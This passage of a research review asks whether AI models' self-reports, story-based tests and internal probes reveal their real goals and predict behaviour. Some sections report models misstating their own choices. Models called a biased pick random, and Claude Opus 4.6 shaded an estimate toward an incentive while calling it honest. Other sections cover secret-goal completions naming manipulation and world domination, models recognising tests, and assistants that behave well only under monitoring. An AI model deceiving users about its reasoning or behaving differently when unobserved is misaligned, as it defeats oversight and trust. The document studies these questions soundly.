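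The researchers measured validity by how often the diagnosis matched the label attached to the profile. For depression, which has four levels, the three versions were right for 3, 6 and 6 of the 15 profiles, while a standard questionnaire that the character filled in was right for 2. Random guessing would get about four right. For suicide risk, the versions were right for 6, 4 and 1, and the questionnaire for 3. On personality traits, the questionnaire did better than all three. Differences of a few profiles out of 15 are too small to show that either method works. The diagnoses were also based on the inkblots and sentences, so these results don't measure the validity of the stories alone.

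Wang and colleagues checked reliability by telling the character that it was in a job interview or a confidential counselling session, and seeing whether its scores changed. When questionnaire scores for suicide risk changed, they mostly moved towards looking healthier (71% of the changes in the interview and 88% in counselling). GenPT scores moved up about as often as down in most comparisons, which the researchers count as resistance to bias. But random scores would also move up as often as down, and for depression and suicide risk, the GenPT scores under the two framings agreed with the original scores no better than chance. The researchers attribute this poor agreement to having only one score per profile.

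### Healthy characters and motivated characters

SCORS-G rates how maturely a story portrays people, so it does not measure the achievement, affiliation or power motive. Motive coding counts what the characters want and do. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) lists what Winter's manual counts as power: a character acts forcefully, controls others, tries to persuade them, gives help nobody asked for, wants to impress or be famous, or stirs strong emotions in others.

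Suppose that in one story a ship's captain sees a young sailor struggling with a knot and ties it for him without being asked, and in another the captain screams at the sailor and locks him below deck. Both stories count for power, but the first would get good ratings on SCORS-G and the second very low ones for aggression and emotional tone. A third story, in which a contented couple watch the river and talk about their childhoods with real understanding, might get the best ratings of all and contain no power or achievement themes.

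The clinical scale's closest dimension to a motive is emotional investment in relationships, which resembles affiliation. Even so, the two scores can differ. A writer who mentions friendly outings in every story, but without depth, would score high for affiliation and only moderately on the clinical scale.

The scale also makes it hard to interpret Dzega and colleagues' main psychological finding, that models do worst on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards, with averages between 4.92 and 5.54. They suggest that training teaches models to avoid hostile content, but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a real inability to portray it. The low averages could also mean that many stories had no conflict in them. Wang and colleagues told their scorer to give a 4 on any dimension for which a story contained no evidence. If Dzega and colleagues' scorers did something similar,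 a peaceful story would get a 4 for aggression.

No published study appears to have applied motive coding to stories that a model wrote as itself. The closest is *Style over Story* (2025), which had models choose from a list of options for a story. Ten of its 50 options for characters concern motives, including protagonists driven by achievement, affiliation and dominance. But picking a protagonist from a list is closer to answering a questionnaire than to inventing a story.

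The missing study would take little work, because Ring has published short scripts that download all three public coders and run them on any list of sentences. Researchers already apply the automatic coders to other kinds of text. For example, *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026) uses Nilsson and colleagues' program to infer motives from people's posts in research on mental health.

He also warns that motive codes need careful interpretation when the text is not a picture story written by a person. The coding programs can disagree on a single sentence. He tried three of them on a sentence from Winter's manual in which the narrator recalls a woman pushing the narrator through the ice while skating, and the memory brings a laugh to the conversation. Experts score the sentence for both affiliation and power. One program marked both, another only power, and the third neither. A language model's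 prose also differs from the prose these programs learned from, which makes his advice to check codes by hand more important.

### Inducing a motive

Motivation researchers accept a theme as a sign of a motive if the theme appears more often when the motive is aroused. Schultheiss lists this first among four criteria for a new measure, which should also predict established signs of the motive, agree with trained coders, and differ from self-reports and from measures of other motives. He applied these criteria even to a very simple measure, a computer count of certain kinds of words, and the counts responded when experimenters aroused people's motives.

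None of the three studies of models tried to induce a motive and then looked for a change in the stories, but two experiments come somewhat close.

In the first, *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), models received a personality profile and wrote a life story of about 8,000 words to fit it. Models then inferred the profile from the story. The recovered traits correlated with the original ones at .750, well above the .37 to .53 from earlier attempts to infer personality from what real people said or wrote. So changing a described personality does change a model's stories. But the profiles contained traits, not motives, and the prompt stated them in words. The correlation may also be high because the models that wrote the stories and those that read them had learned the same associations between words and personalities from similar text. The study therefore doesn't show that a model's stories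 would reveal a personality nobody had described to it.

The second is part of the GenPT study. Before the test, Wang and colleagues gave each character a long counselling conversation with a sympathetic psychologist who helped it cope, then looked for a drop in depression. Three models scored the same responses. The average score changed by 0.80 on the four-level scale with one model, but by only 0.07 and 0.00 with the other two. The questionnaire score changed by 0.08. If the counselling changed what the characters wrote, only one of the three scoring models detected it. Depression is also a state of mind, not a motive, and it belonged to the character in the profile rather than to the language model.

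A true arousal study of a model would face a problem that is milder in people. If the prompt says that the model has just won a hard contest, its next story may be about winning simply because language models continue the themes of the text in front of them, so the theme count would rise even without any motive. With people, researchers can avoid words, as Klinger did with his silent video. For a model, the equivalent might be training that never mentions the motive. Researchers could reward one copy of a model for choosing harder number puzzles and another for choosing easier ones, then ask both for picture stories. If the first copy wrote more about striving and high standards, that would be good evidence that the stories reflect something in its conduct. A quicker version could take the patterns that Kocielnik and colleagues extracted from models' decisions in risk games and add them to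 a model's internal activity while it writes.

Models do have one advantage as subjects. The reliability of people's story scores is in dispute partly because one person writes only a few stories. If any two stories by the same writer agree only weakly, with a correlation *r*, the reliability of a total over *k* stories is

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* at .10, eight stories give a reliability of .47, while 63 stories give .88 and 500 give .98. A model can write 500 stories in an afternoon and start each one in a new conversation, so Atkinson's argument that one story partly satisfies the motive and changes the next does not apply. This is probably why Dzega and colleagues could estimate each model's average score so precisely. But a precise score from 500 stories could reflect the model's writing habits instead of its motives.

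### A trained way of writing

Post-training directly shapes how models write stories, because raters compare stories and reward the ones they like. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave similar prompts to ChatGPT and to 100 students, and found that ChatGPT's stories contained more positive emotion and fewer personal pronouns. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares stories that people and five models wrote about sequences of images from films. The people's stories had much higher perplexity, which means that each next word was harder for a language model to predict. This was true for both prompts and for every model used to measure perplexity.

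A cheerful style could affect motive scores. Winter's manual counts praise for someone's performance as achievement, and happy feelings within a relationship as affiliation. A model whose training favoured upbeat stories would score points for both, even if it never chose a hard task or a friendly act over an alternative. A model that learned to avoid cruelty in its stories would score lower on power. Researchers correct people's scores for story length, and they could try to correct models' scores for cheerfulness. But this might remove real evidence of a motive, since the same training could have made a model both write warmly and act warmly.

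If most assistants write much the same story about a picture, their scores will differ too little to show which has more of a given motive. Blandfort and Pawar had a similar problem when one model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour about as well as they predicted its own.

### Recognising the test

People who take the picture-story exercise usually do not know what the coders count, and Ring gives this as a reason to trust it more than a questionnaire. But a model may have been trained on the coding manuals and many discussions of the original cards. When Wang and colleagues showed one of the cards to Gemini, it named the test, gave the card's number and listed the usual interpretations. This weakens one of Kundu and Goswami's reasons for choosing the test, which was that they thought its pictures were hard to find online.

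That demonstration is weaker than it looks. Gemini's reply also mentioned GenPT by name, so it apparently had some information about the researchers' own project, which may have steered it toward psychological tests. The demonstration also used only one model. Still, models have very likely learned about such a famous test, so Wang and colleagues were right to have new pictures made.

Even with new pictures, a model can tell that it is taking a test, because GenPT's instructions tell it to engage with "the projective test stimuli" in character. Dzega and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave more socially desirable questionnaire answers once they could infer that they were being assessed. It is unknown whether models do this with stories. A simple check would be to present the same pictures as part of an ordinary request, such as one for magazine captions or a bedtime story, and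 compare the scores with those from the test instructions. A large difference would be hard to interpret, however, because Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's choices also change with the kind of text it is writing.

### The characters' motives and the author's

Motive coding counts the wishes and actions of a story's characters, but a good writer can invent characters with any motive. Researchers can still infer a person's motives from the stories without assuming that people write about themselves, because experimentally arousing a motive changes what people write and the scores predict behavior. No such evidence yet supports this inference for language models.

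The story also has more than one possible author. According to Marks and colleagues, the network plays the Assistant, and the Assistant invents the people in the story. GenPT adds another layer by having the model play an anime character who then invents a story. Wang and colleagues define the subject of their test as the model together with its profile, and they compare the results with that profile. A good score would therefore show that the model plays its part convincingly, but it would not reveal the model's own goals.

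The same distinction matters for research on how models represent motives internally. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, look inside a model for signs of other people's motives, not its own. In one scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened, and either stays silent or reports it. The model then rates how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague.

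Wu and Shi compared these ratings with a *probe*, a simple formula that converts a model's internal activity into a score. They made one for each motive from texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They put the probe's score and the model's rating on one scale, on which 0 matches texts that state the opposite motive and 1 matches texts that state the motive itself. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the Gemma model they studied gave these results:

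| Motive of the doctor | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model rated the doctor's good motives well above the internal reading, while the differences for the bad motives could be due to chance. This result is not evidence that the model has hidden goals, because it was rating the doctor's motives. The method is still attractive for studying goals because it found a gap between what a model represents and what it reports.

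Wu and Shi also checked that their probes could detect a motive when one was present. When they added a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge, the internal reading and the rating for wishing harm rose by 0.24 and 0.20, respectively. Arousal studies use the same logic. To run this check on probes for a model's own motives, researchers would need examples in which the model is known to have the motive and others in which it is known not to. Copies of a model with different rewards for the same tasks might provide them.

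Their results suggest another problem for story tests. When asked to complete a sentence about why an employee had acted, the model mentioned a wish to harm colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, while people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. Once the story included a grudge, the model mentioned it in 55% to 93% of its answers. If a model assumes that people mean well unless told otherwise, the characters in its picture stories probably won't often manipulate or humiliate each other. It would then score low on power because of its view of people, whatever its own goals were.

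### Unfinished sentences about secret goals

Sentence completion is another indirect test. Claude Opus 4's answer about paperclips, which Marks and colleagues reported, completed a private thought that began "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The blog post *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* describes running the same prompt 100 times each on Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.5, then having a Claude model sort the answers.

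| Secret goal | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silly or absurd | 26% | 3% |
| Helpful or benevolent | 15% | 5% |
| Paperclips | 13% | 18% |
| World domination or harm | 10% | 10% |
| Manipulation or power | 8% | 38% |
| Flattery or winning trust | 5% | 6% |
| Self-preservation | 4% | 2% |
| Other | 19% | 18% |

The answers included building a space colony on Pluto, converting users to Catholicism and finding a girlfriend. Answers this varied are hard to reconcile with one stable hidden goal. The prompt also assumes that the model has a secret goal, so a model without one has to make one up or reject the premise. Opus 4.5 often rejected it, taking back the goal in 58% of its answers, compared with 4% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 also sometimes wrote that somebody else must have inserted the thought.

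The rise in answers about manipulation and power, from 8 in 100 to 38 in 100, is too large to be chance. Training may have changed the model's idea of what an AI with a secret would be hiding. That explanation is at least as likely as Opus 4.5 being much more manipulative than Opus 4, which is what we would conclude if we treated the sentences as a test of motives. Commenters on the post suggested that the models were role-playing or suspected a test. One added that a model with no secret goal would have to hallucinate one, and that a friendly character would tend to make it funny.

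Two comparisons would help show whether the answers reveal a model's own motives. Researchers could give the same models a sentence about some other AI system's secret goal, and similar answers would reflect stock ideas about AI. They could also train a copy of a model to pursue a particular aim, without ever describing that aim, and see whether the copy named it more often than the original did. The blog post includes neither comparison. It also could not cover later models because, starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped letting users write the beginning of Claude's answers, for safety reasons.

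## Do AI reports and indirect measures predict different behaviour?

The main evidence that people have two sets of motives is that their scores on story tests predict how hard they work, while their scores on questionnaires predict what they choose. Nobody has validated a story test for language models, so researchers have mostly asked models what they prefer and checked whether the answers predict the advice they give, the requests they refuse and how well they work. So far the answers have predicted models' choices well and the quality of their work poorly.

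### Advice, refusals and accuracy

The most direct test comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two unnamed companies on 72 possible recipients of a donation. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs, and turned the answers into scores like those used to rate chess players. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two orders correlated at .91 or .92 in every model.

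Then, in separate conversations, they looked at what the models did.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 between recipients | .80 to .91 in all five |
| Refusing to advise | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five (.57 to .83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Two models slightly better for preferred recipients, one slightly worse, two no relation |
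| Completing longer tasks with tools | No relation found in any model |

The high correlations for advice are less impressive than they look, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question. The request for advice also included an acknowledgement that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

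The refusals are better evidence, because nobody had asked the models when they would refuse. The reasons for refusing also varied with the recipient. When three of the models refused to advise on the recipients they favoured most, they nearly always called the choice a personal decision. For those they favoured least, more than a quarter of their refusals appealed to neutrality instead. A user who saw only one of these refusals could not have known that the reason varied.

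For the reading questions, the prompt told the model that a user was in a competition and that correct answers would earn money for a named recipient. One model's accuracy correlated with its preferences at .64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The correlation can be high despite this small difference because the researchers measured accuracy on 9,427 questions for each recipient, which removes most of the random error. On the longer tasks, they compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

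Two explanations have been suggested for the weak results on performance. Training to be helpful may push a model to answer correctly whoever benefits, or the model's preferences may be associations learned from text that are too weak to affect its work. If helpfulness training is the reason, preferences might matter more in situations that the training did not cover.

A model's stated preferences can also predict choices that are not supposed to depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, and in separate conversations asked them to pick at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. The correlation between a model's rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity ranged from .46 to .82 across models. The correlation vanished when the models could call a tool that flipped a coin. Without the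 tool, their picks tended to follow their ratings, but they mostly told the user that the pick was random. The models may have been picking what they thought best for the friends, and for Claude Opus 4.8 that explanation fits better than its own preferences do.

### Trying harder

A yes-or-no question leaves a model little room to make more effort, so Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

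Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece. Both prompts described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the piece won. In one prompt the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two versions without seeing the outcomes. In other comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompt in ways unrelated to the model's ranking.

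| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Rough difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0.04 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 0.4 |
| Plea for the greatest possible effort, against none | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | −0.3 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the win rates. It assumes that the judged quality of the pieces follows a bell curve with the same spread under both prompts. The difference, in standard deviations, is then

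difference = √2 × *z*,

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For 76.8% *z* is 0.73, so the difference is about 1.0. The 95% confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and even its upper end corresponds to a difference of only about 0.13.

The plea for effort produced better essays than the baseline, so the models were not already doing their best when the preferred outcomes failed to improve their writing. The rewards also do not seem to have been too small. Larger gaps in preference did not produce larger differences in quality, and the models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference.

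The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and this is harder to rule out. Harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt lowered writing quality, so the models did not simply ignore what the money was for. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models not to support, so the worse writing may be a partial refusal. The study also had no human comparison. Someone who would rather save a thousand lives than ten might not write a better essay because a stranger promised to save the thousand.

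In McClelland's terms, a plea for effort is a social incentive, and models evidently respond to it. The plea made the incident reports 66 words longer on average. But it is also an instruction, and an assistant that follows instructions would write longer, more polished text whether or not it had anything like a motive.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* found a closer match between reports and effort. Five older models rated their motivation from 0 to 100 for more than 1,300 tasks and did the tasks in separate conversations. These ratings correlated at .33 with the quality of the work, as another model judged it, and at .31 with how much effort it seemed to show. When the models rated their motivation after a task, with their own answer in view, the correlations were .41 and .44. When offered two tasks, the models tended to choose the one they had rated higher. The researchers stopped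 them before they began the chosen task, so the experiment measured only their choices.

These correlations compare different tasks, which differ in more than their appeal. The set included physical actions and illegal requests, which a model will presumably rate low and also do badly or refuse. The models' combined ratings of their mastery and fear also correlated at .80 with their overall motivation, so a high rating may partly reflect an expectation of doing the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

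The same paper also varied the incentive by putting a sentence about money, punishment or purpose before the task. Sentences meant to motivate the models reliably raised their ratings but improved their work only in some cases. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both. In every model except Llama 3.1, threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain, a pattern that resembles people's dislike of losses.

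One experiment did find that every model made more attempts to send money to some recipients than to others. Betley and colleagues told models to transfer bitcoin with a tool that always returned an error, and counted each model's attempts before it gave up. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient, and 68% of Gemini's runs in that condition were still going when the researchers cut them off after 300 turns. GPT-5.5 did not try especially hard when it could choose.

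This exploratory result is evidence against the claim that models' preferences never affect effort, but the behaviour may not be effort in the sense that matters for the human theory. Brunstein and Hoyer counted continuing with a task as a choice, and this was the outcome that students' questionnaire scores predicted. Retrying a failed payment looks more like a decision to continue than working faster or writing better.

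### General traits and specific intentions

Broad questions also predict people's behaviour badly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) give typical correlations of about .20 between people's personality traits and particular acts, and .47 between stating an intention to do a specific thing and doing it. They asked 11 models about both traits and intentions before four tasks: a card game about risk, a test of whether a model gives in to others, a test of how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a word-sorting test for social bias.

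When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions correlated with their conduct at .40 on average across the first three tasks, close to the figure for people. Personality traits predicted almost nothing. But a model that can see its earlier answers may act to stay consistent with them. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation held for confidence and social bias but fell sharply for giving in to others. The models' conduct on that last task varied from one conversation to the next, so reports had no stable behaviour to predict.

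For social bias, the link in the shared conversation was negative (−.59). The more firmly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more its sorting followed stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. A simpler reading is that the reports were wrong in a consistent direction. A researcher who knew the link was negative could still use the reports to predict behaviour, but they would mislead a user who took them at face value.

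### What reports predict in people and in models

The results for models look similar to Brunstein and Maier's for people. Models' stated preferences predict their advice, refusals and choices between options, but have little effect on the quality of their work. Part of the resemblance may come from how researchers measure preferences in models. They usually have the model choose between two things, so it is not surprising that the results predict its other choices. People who fill in a motive questionnaire describe their habits in general, and a general description is less like the decision it is used to predict.

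In people, self-reports predict effort only weakly, but the stories they tell about pictures do predict it. Without a second measure that predicts the effort models' reports miss, the results for models fit a simpler account, in which models have preferences that affect their choices but nothing that works like a drive to perform.

### Measures that could fill the gap

Some influences on a model's behaviour are missing from its reports, so an indirect measure could predict behaviour that the reports do not. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all living giraffes have, and told it that a good cause would receive money if its estimate was 40 million or less. In one run, the summary of its reasoning started with an estimate of 54 million and lowered it over several revisions to 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. The researchers found the bias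 by reversing the condition and comparing the answers. This method can reveal an influence in one situation, but it does not measure a general disposition.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closer to a general measure. They gave versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 cases from four areas of medical diagnosis. Each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill and, separately, chose whether to call the patient ill, call the patient healthy or defer the decision. The researchers used these answers to work out how heavily the model weighted each kind of mistake.

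Leaving out the option to defer, the reasoning is short. Let *p* be the probability of illness, *m* the cost of missing an illness and *f* the cost of a false alarm. Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of *p* × *m*, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *f*. A consistent model should therefore call the patient ill whenever

*p* > *f* ÷ (*f* + *m*).

In an invented example, a model reports that missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it should diagnose illness whenever its probability is above 10%. If it diagnoses illness only above about 40%, it is treating a missed illness as only 1.5 times as bad.

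All the models had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions, and the costs inferred from their choices described those decisions substantially better than the stated ones. This is a poor comparison with people, because the indirect measure beat the report on choices, where people's self-reports are strongest. The researchers also fitted the costs to diagnoses in order to explain diagnoses, whereas picture stories are interesting because they can predict things very unlike writing a story, such as solving anagrams or being promoted. A measure based on one kind of choice may not extend to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about a partner's payoff and about the environment in simple one-off decisions than in strategic games.

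Word-association tests are a closer counterpart to the indirect tests that psychologists use, and the evidence on them conflicts. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that word associations predicted discriminatory decisions in models that appear unbiased when asked directly. This is probably the closest match to the missing evidence, but it concerns social bias, not goals. Slama and colleagues also point out that measuring associations and decisions in the same session may let the first influence the second. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs but did not systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs.

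Nobody, then, appears to have shown that an indirect measure of a model's goals predicts conduct that its reports miss.

### Four models, two goals and two self-descriptions

Researchers can give some copies of a model something like an implicit motive and other copies something like a self-image, which they cannot do with groups of people. No published study appears to have done this in full, so the design below is a proposal.

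The researchers would start with the training suggested earlier for testing picture stories, rewarding half the copies of an assistant for choosing harder number puzzles and half for choosing easier ones. They would also use example answers to train half of each group to describe themselves as fond of a challenge, and the other half as fond of simple, routine work. The self-description would fit the trained goal in two of the four resulting kinds of model and contradict it in the other two.

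Each kind of model would then face three tests, in separate conversations:

- a questionnaire about how much it likes challenges, with the same questions asked about AI systems in general
- several hundred stories about pictures, requested as ordinary creative writing, which an automatic coder would score for achievement
- choices between harder and easier tasks of kinds that the training did not include, such as translation or programming

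The three views of AI reports predict different results.

| Test | Reports and goals have separate training histories | One character produces both | Models have little of their own to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Follows the trained description | Follows both the description and the goal | Follows the trained description, and answers about AI systems in general shift with it |
| Stories | Follow the trained goal | Follow both | Follow neither |
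| Choices in new tasks | Follow the trained goal | Follow both | Follow neither |

The row for stories is the least certain because it depends on a story test working for models as it does for people. The predictions about choices in the last column draw on evidence that models' preferences change with the task. Someone could believe that models' reports are generic without accepting that their preferences change in this way.

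The analysis would be simple. Suppose, in an invented result, that models with the hard-puzzle reward choose the harder new task 80% of the time if they describe themselves as liking challenges and 70% if they do not, and that the corresponding rates for the easy-puzzle reward are 30% and 20%. The effect of the goal is

(80 + 70) ÷ 2 − (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 50 points,

and the effect of the self-description is

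(80 + 30) ÷ 2 − (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

If the reverse held for the questionnaire, with the description having a large effect and the goal a small one, the models would have the crossed pattern that McClelland's theory requires in people. A third factor such as general ability could not explain this pattern, because the researchers would assign both kinds of training.

The hard part would be giving the copies a goal at all. If they learned to prefer hard number puzzles but chose translations and programs as before, they would have acquired only a narrow habit, and there would be no operative goal for their self-descriptions to match or contradict. Agarwal's recipe model shows how easily this happens. Researchers would also need to train several copies of each kind of model and count each training run as one observation, since thousands of answers from one copy reveal little about how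 the next would turn out.

The stories could mislead as well. A model trained on many sentences about loving a challenge might put similar sentences into its stories because training made those words more likely, and coders would count them as evidence of the motive. If the stories reflected that learned description rather than the model's goal, they would measure the same thing as a questionnaire.

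A fourth test, closer to Brunstein and Hoyer's design, could give all the models the same difficult writing task, with no choice about it. Judges could then compare the quality of the writing, as Zhou and Ackerman's judges did. If the models follow the human pattern, the trained goal should affect quality more than the self-description does. Even a clear result would show only that training can produce such a split. A developer would have to give the same tests to an assistant at several stages of its real training to find out whether ordinary post-training produces one.

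### Evidence from inside the model

Some alignment researchers think that behavioural testing alone will never be enough, because models with different aims can behave identically in almost every situation. An assistant that helps because it tracks what is good for the user and one that complies when it detects monitoring would give the same answers in a test. They would differ when nobody was watching, which researchers cannot easily observe. These researchers therefore want to combine behavioural evidence with evidence from a model's internal activity, and with experiments in which rival explanations predict different results. They also suggest reconstructing the priorities a model acts on, including which ones override others, and comparing them with the written principles its developer used in training.

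A first step is to find out whether a model's internal activity predicts its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) tested this in Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers had the model choose between many pairs of tasks and gave each task a score that fitted the choices. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it read each task, and fitted a formula, called a probe, to predict the scores from this activity. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated at .86 with those from the model's choices, and it correctly predicted which of two tasks the model would choose 77% of the time.

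A probe like this needs neither a story nor a self-report, so it is a promising candidate for an indirect measure. But the researchers both trained and tested it on choices, as Yamin and colleagues did with their inferred costs. A more informative test would use tasks on which the probe and the model's own motivation ratings disagree, and compare how well each predicts the quality of the model's work.

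Interventions can go further because they show causation. In the earlier steering experiment on risk-taking, for example, patterns from a model's own decisions changed how it played but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. The same method would suit the four proposed models. Researchers could look for an internal pattern that separates copies rewarded for hard puzzles from copies rewarded for easy ones, using only pairs with the same self-description. If adding that pattern to an untrained copy made it choose harder tasks of every kind without changing its self-description, that would be good evidence of a goal that the report leaves out.

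### Training for consistency

Developers could also try to close the gap by rewarding a model when its reports and its conduct agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary training cannot do this because it scores each answer separately. It misses flattery, for example, because a reply that agrees with the user may look sensible until someone compares it with the reply given to a user with the opposite opinion.

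They propose scoring groups of related answers together. In one version, training would maximise

ordinary score + λ × consistency,

where consistency is 0 if the answers in a group fit together and −1 if they do not, and λ sets how much this matters. A group can include a model's description of its own behaviour along with examples of that behaviour.

The formula alone does not determine whether training changes the model's report or its behaviour. Suppose a model says that it never abandons a correct answer under pressure, but does so 30% of the time. Training can remove the penalty by teaching it to report 30% or by teaching it to stop giving in. Pres and colleagues call the first kind of training *self-description* and the second *self-alignment*. A model that always gave in and said so would also be perfectly consistent, so they keep the ordinary score in the formula. They also cite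 a study in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

Whether to correct the report or change the conduct depends on what the training is for. Someone who wants to find out a model's goals should correct only the report, because changing the conduct would alter what they are trying to measure. A developer who is satisfied with an assistant's description of itself will want to change its conduct to match. Instructions are unlikely to be enough, since the models Yamin and colleagues studied had trouble adopting costs specified in a prompt.

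Training may not be able to change a model's self-reports without also changing its behaviour, or the reverse. Pres and colleagues expect a model that describes itself accurately to be easier to correct, and a better-behaved model to be easier to describe. Blandfort and Pawar had a less encouraging result when they tried to teach models about their own habits, because the training changed the habits and left some models with outdated descriptions. A developer would have to measure behaviour again after each round of training and correct the report to match.

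Such training would also make agreement between reports and behaviour weaker evidence than it is now. A model could learn to act as it describes itself in situations like those its developers check, but behave differently in a long task that nobody scored. The best test would therefore use kinds of behaviour that the consistency training never included.
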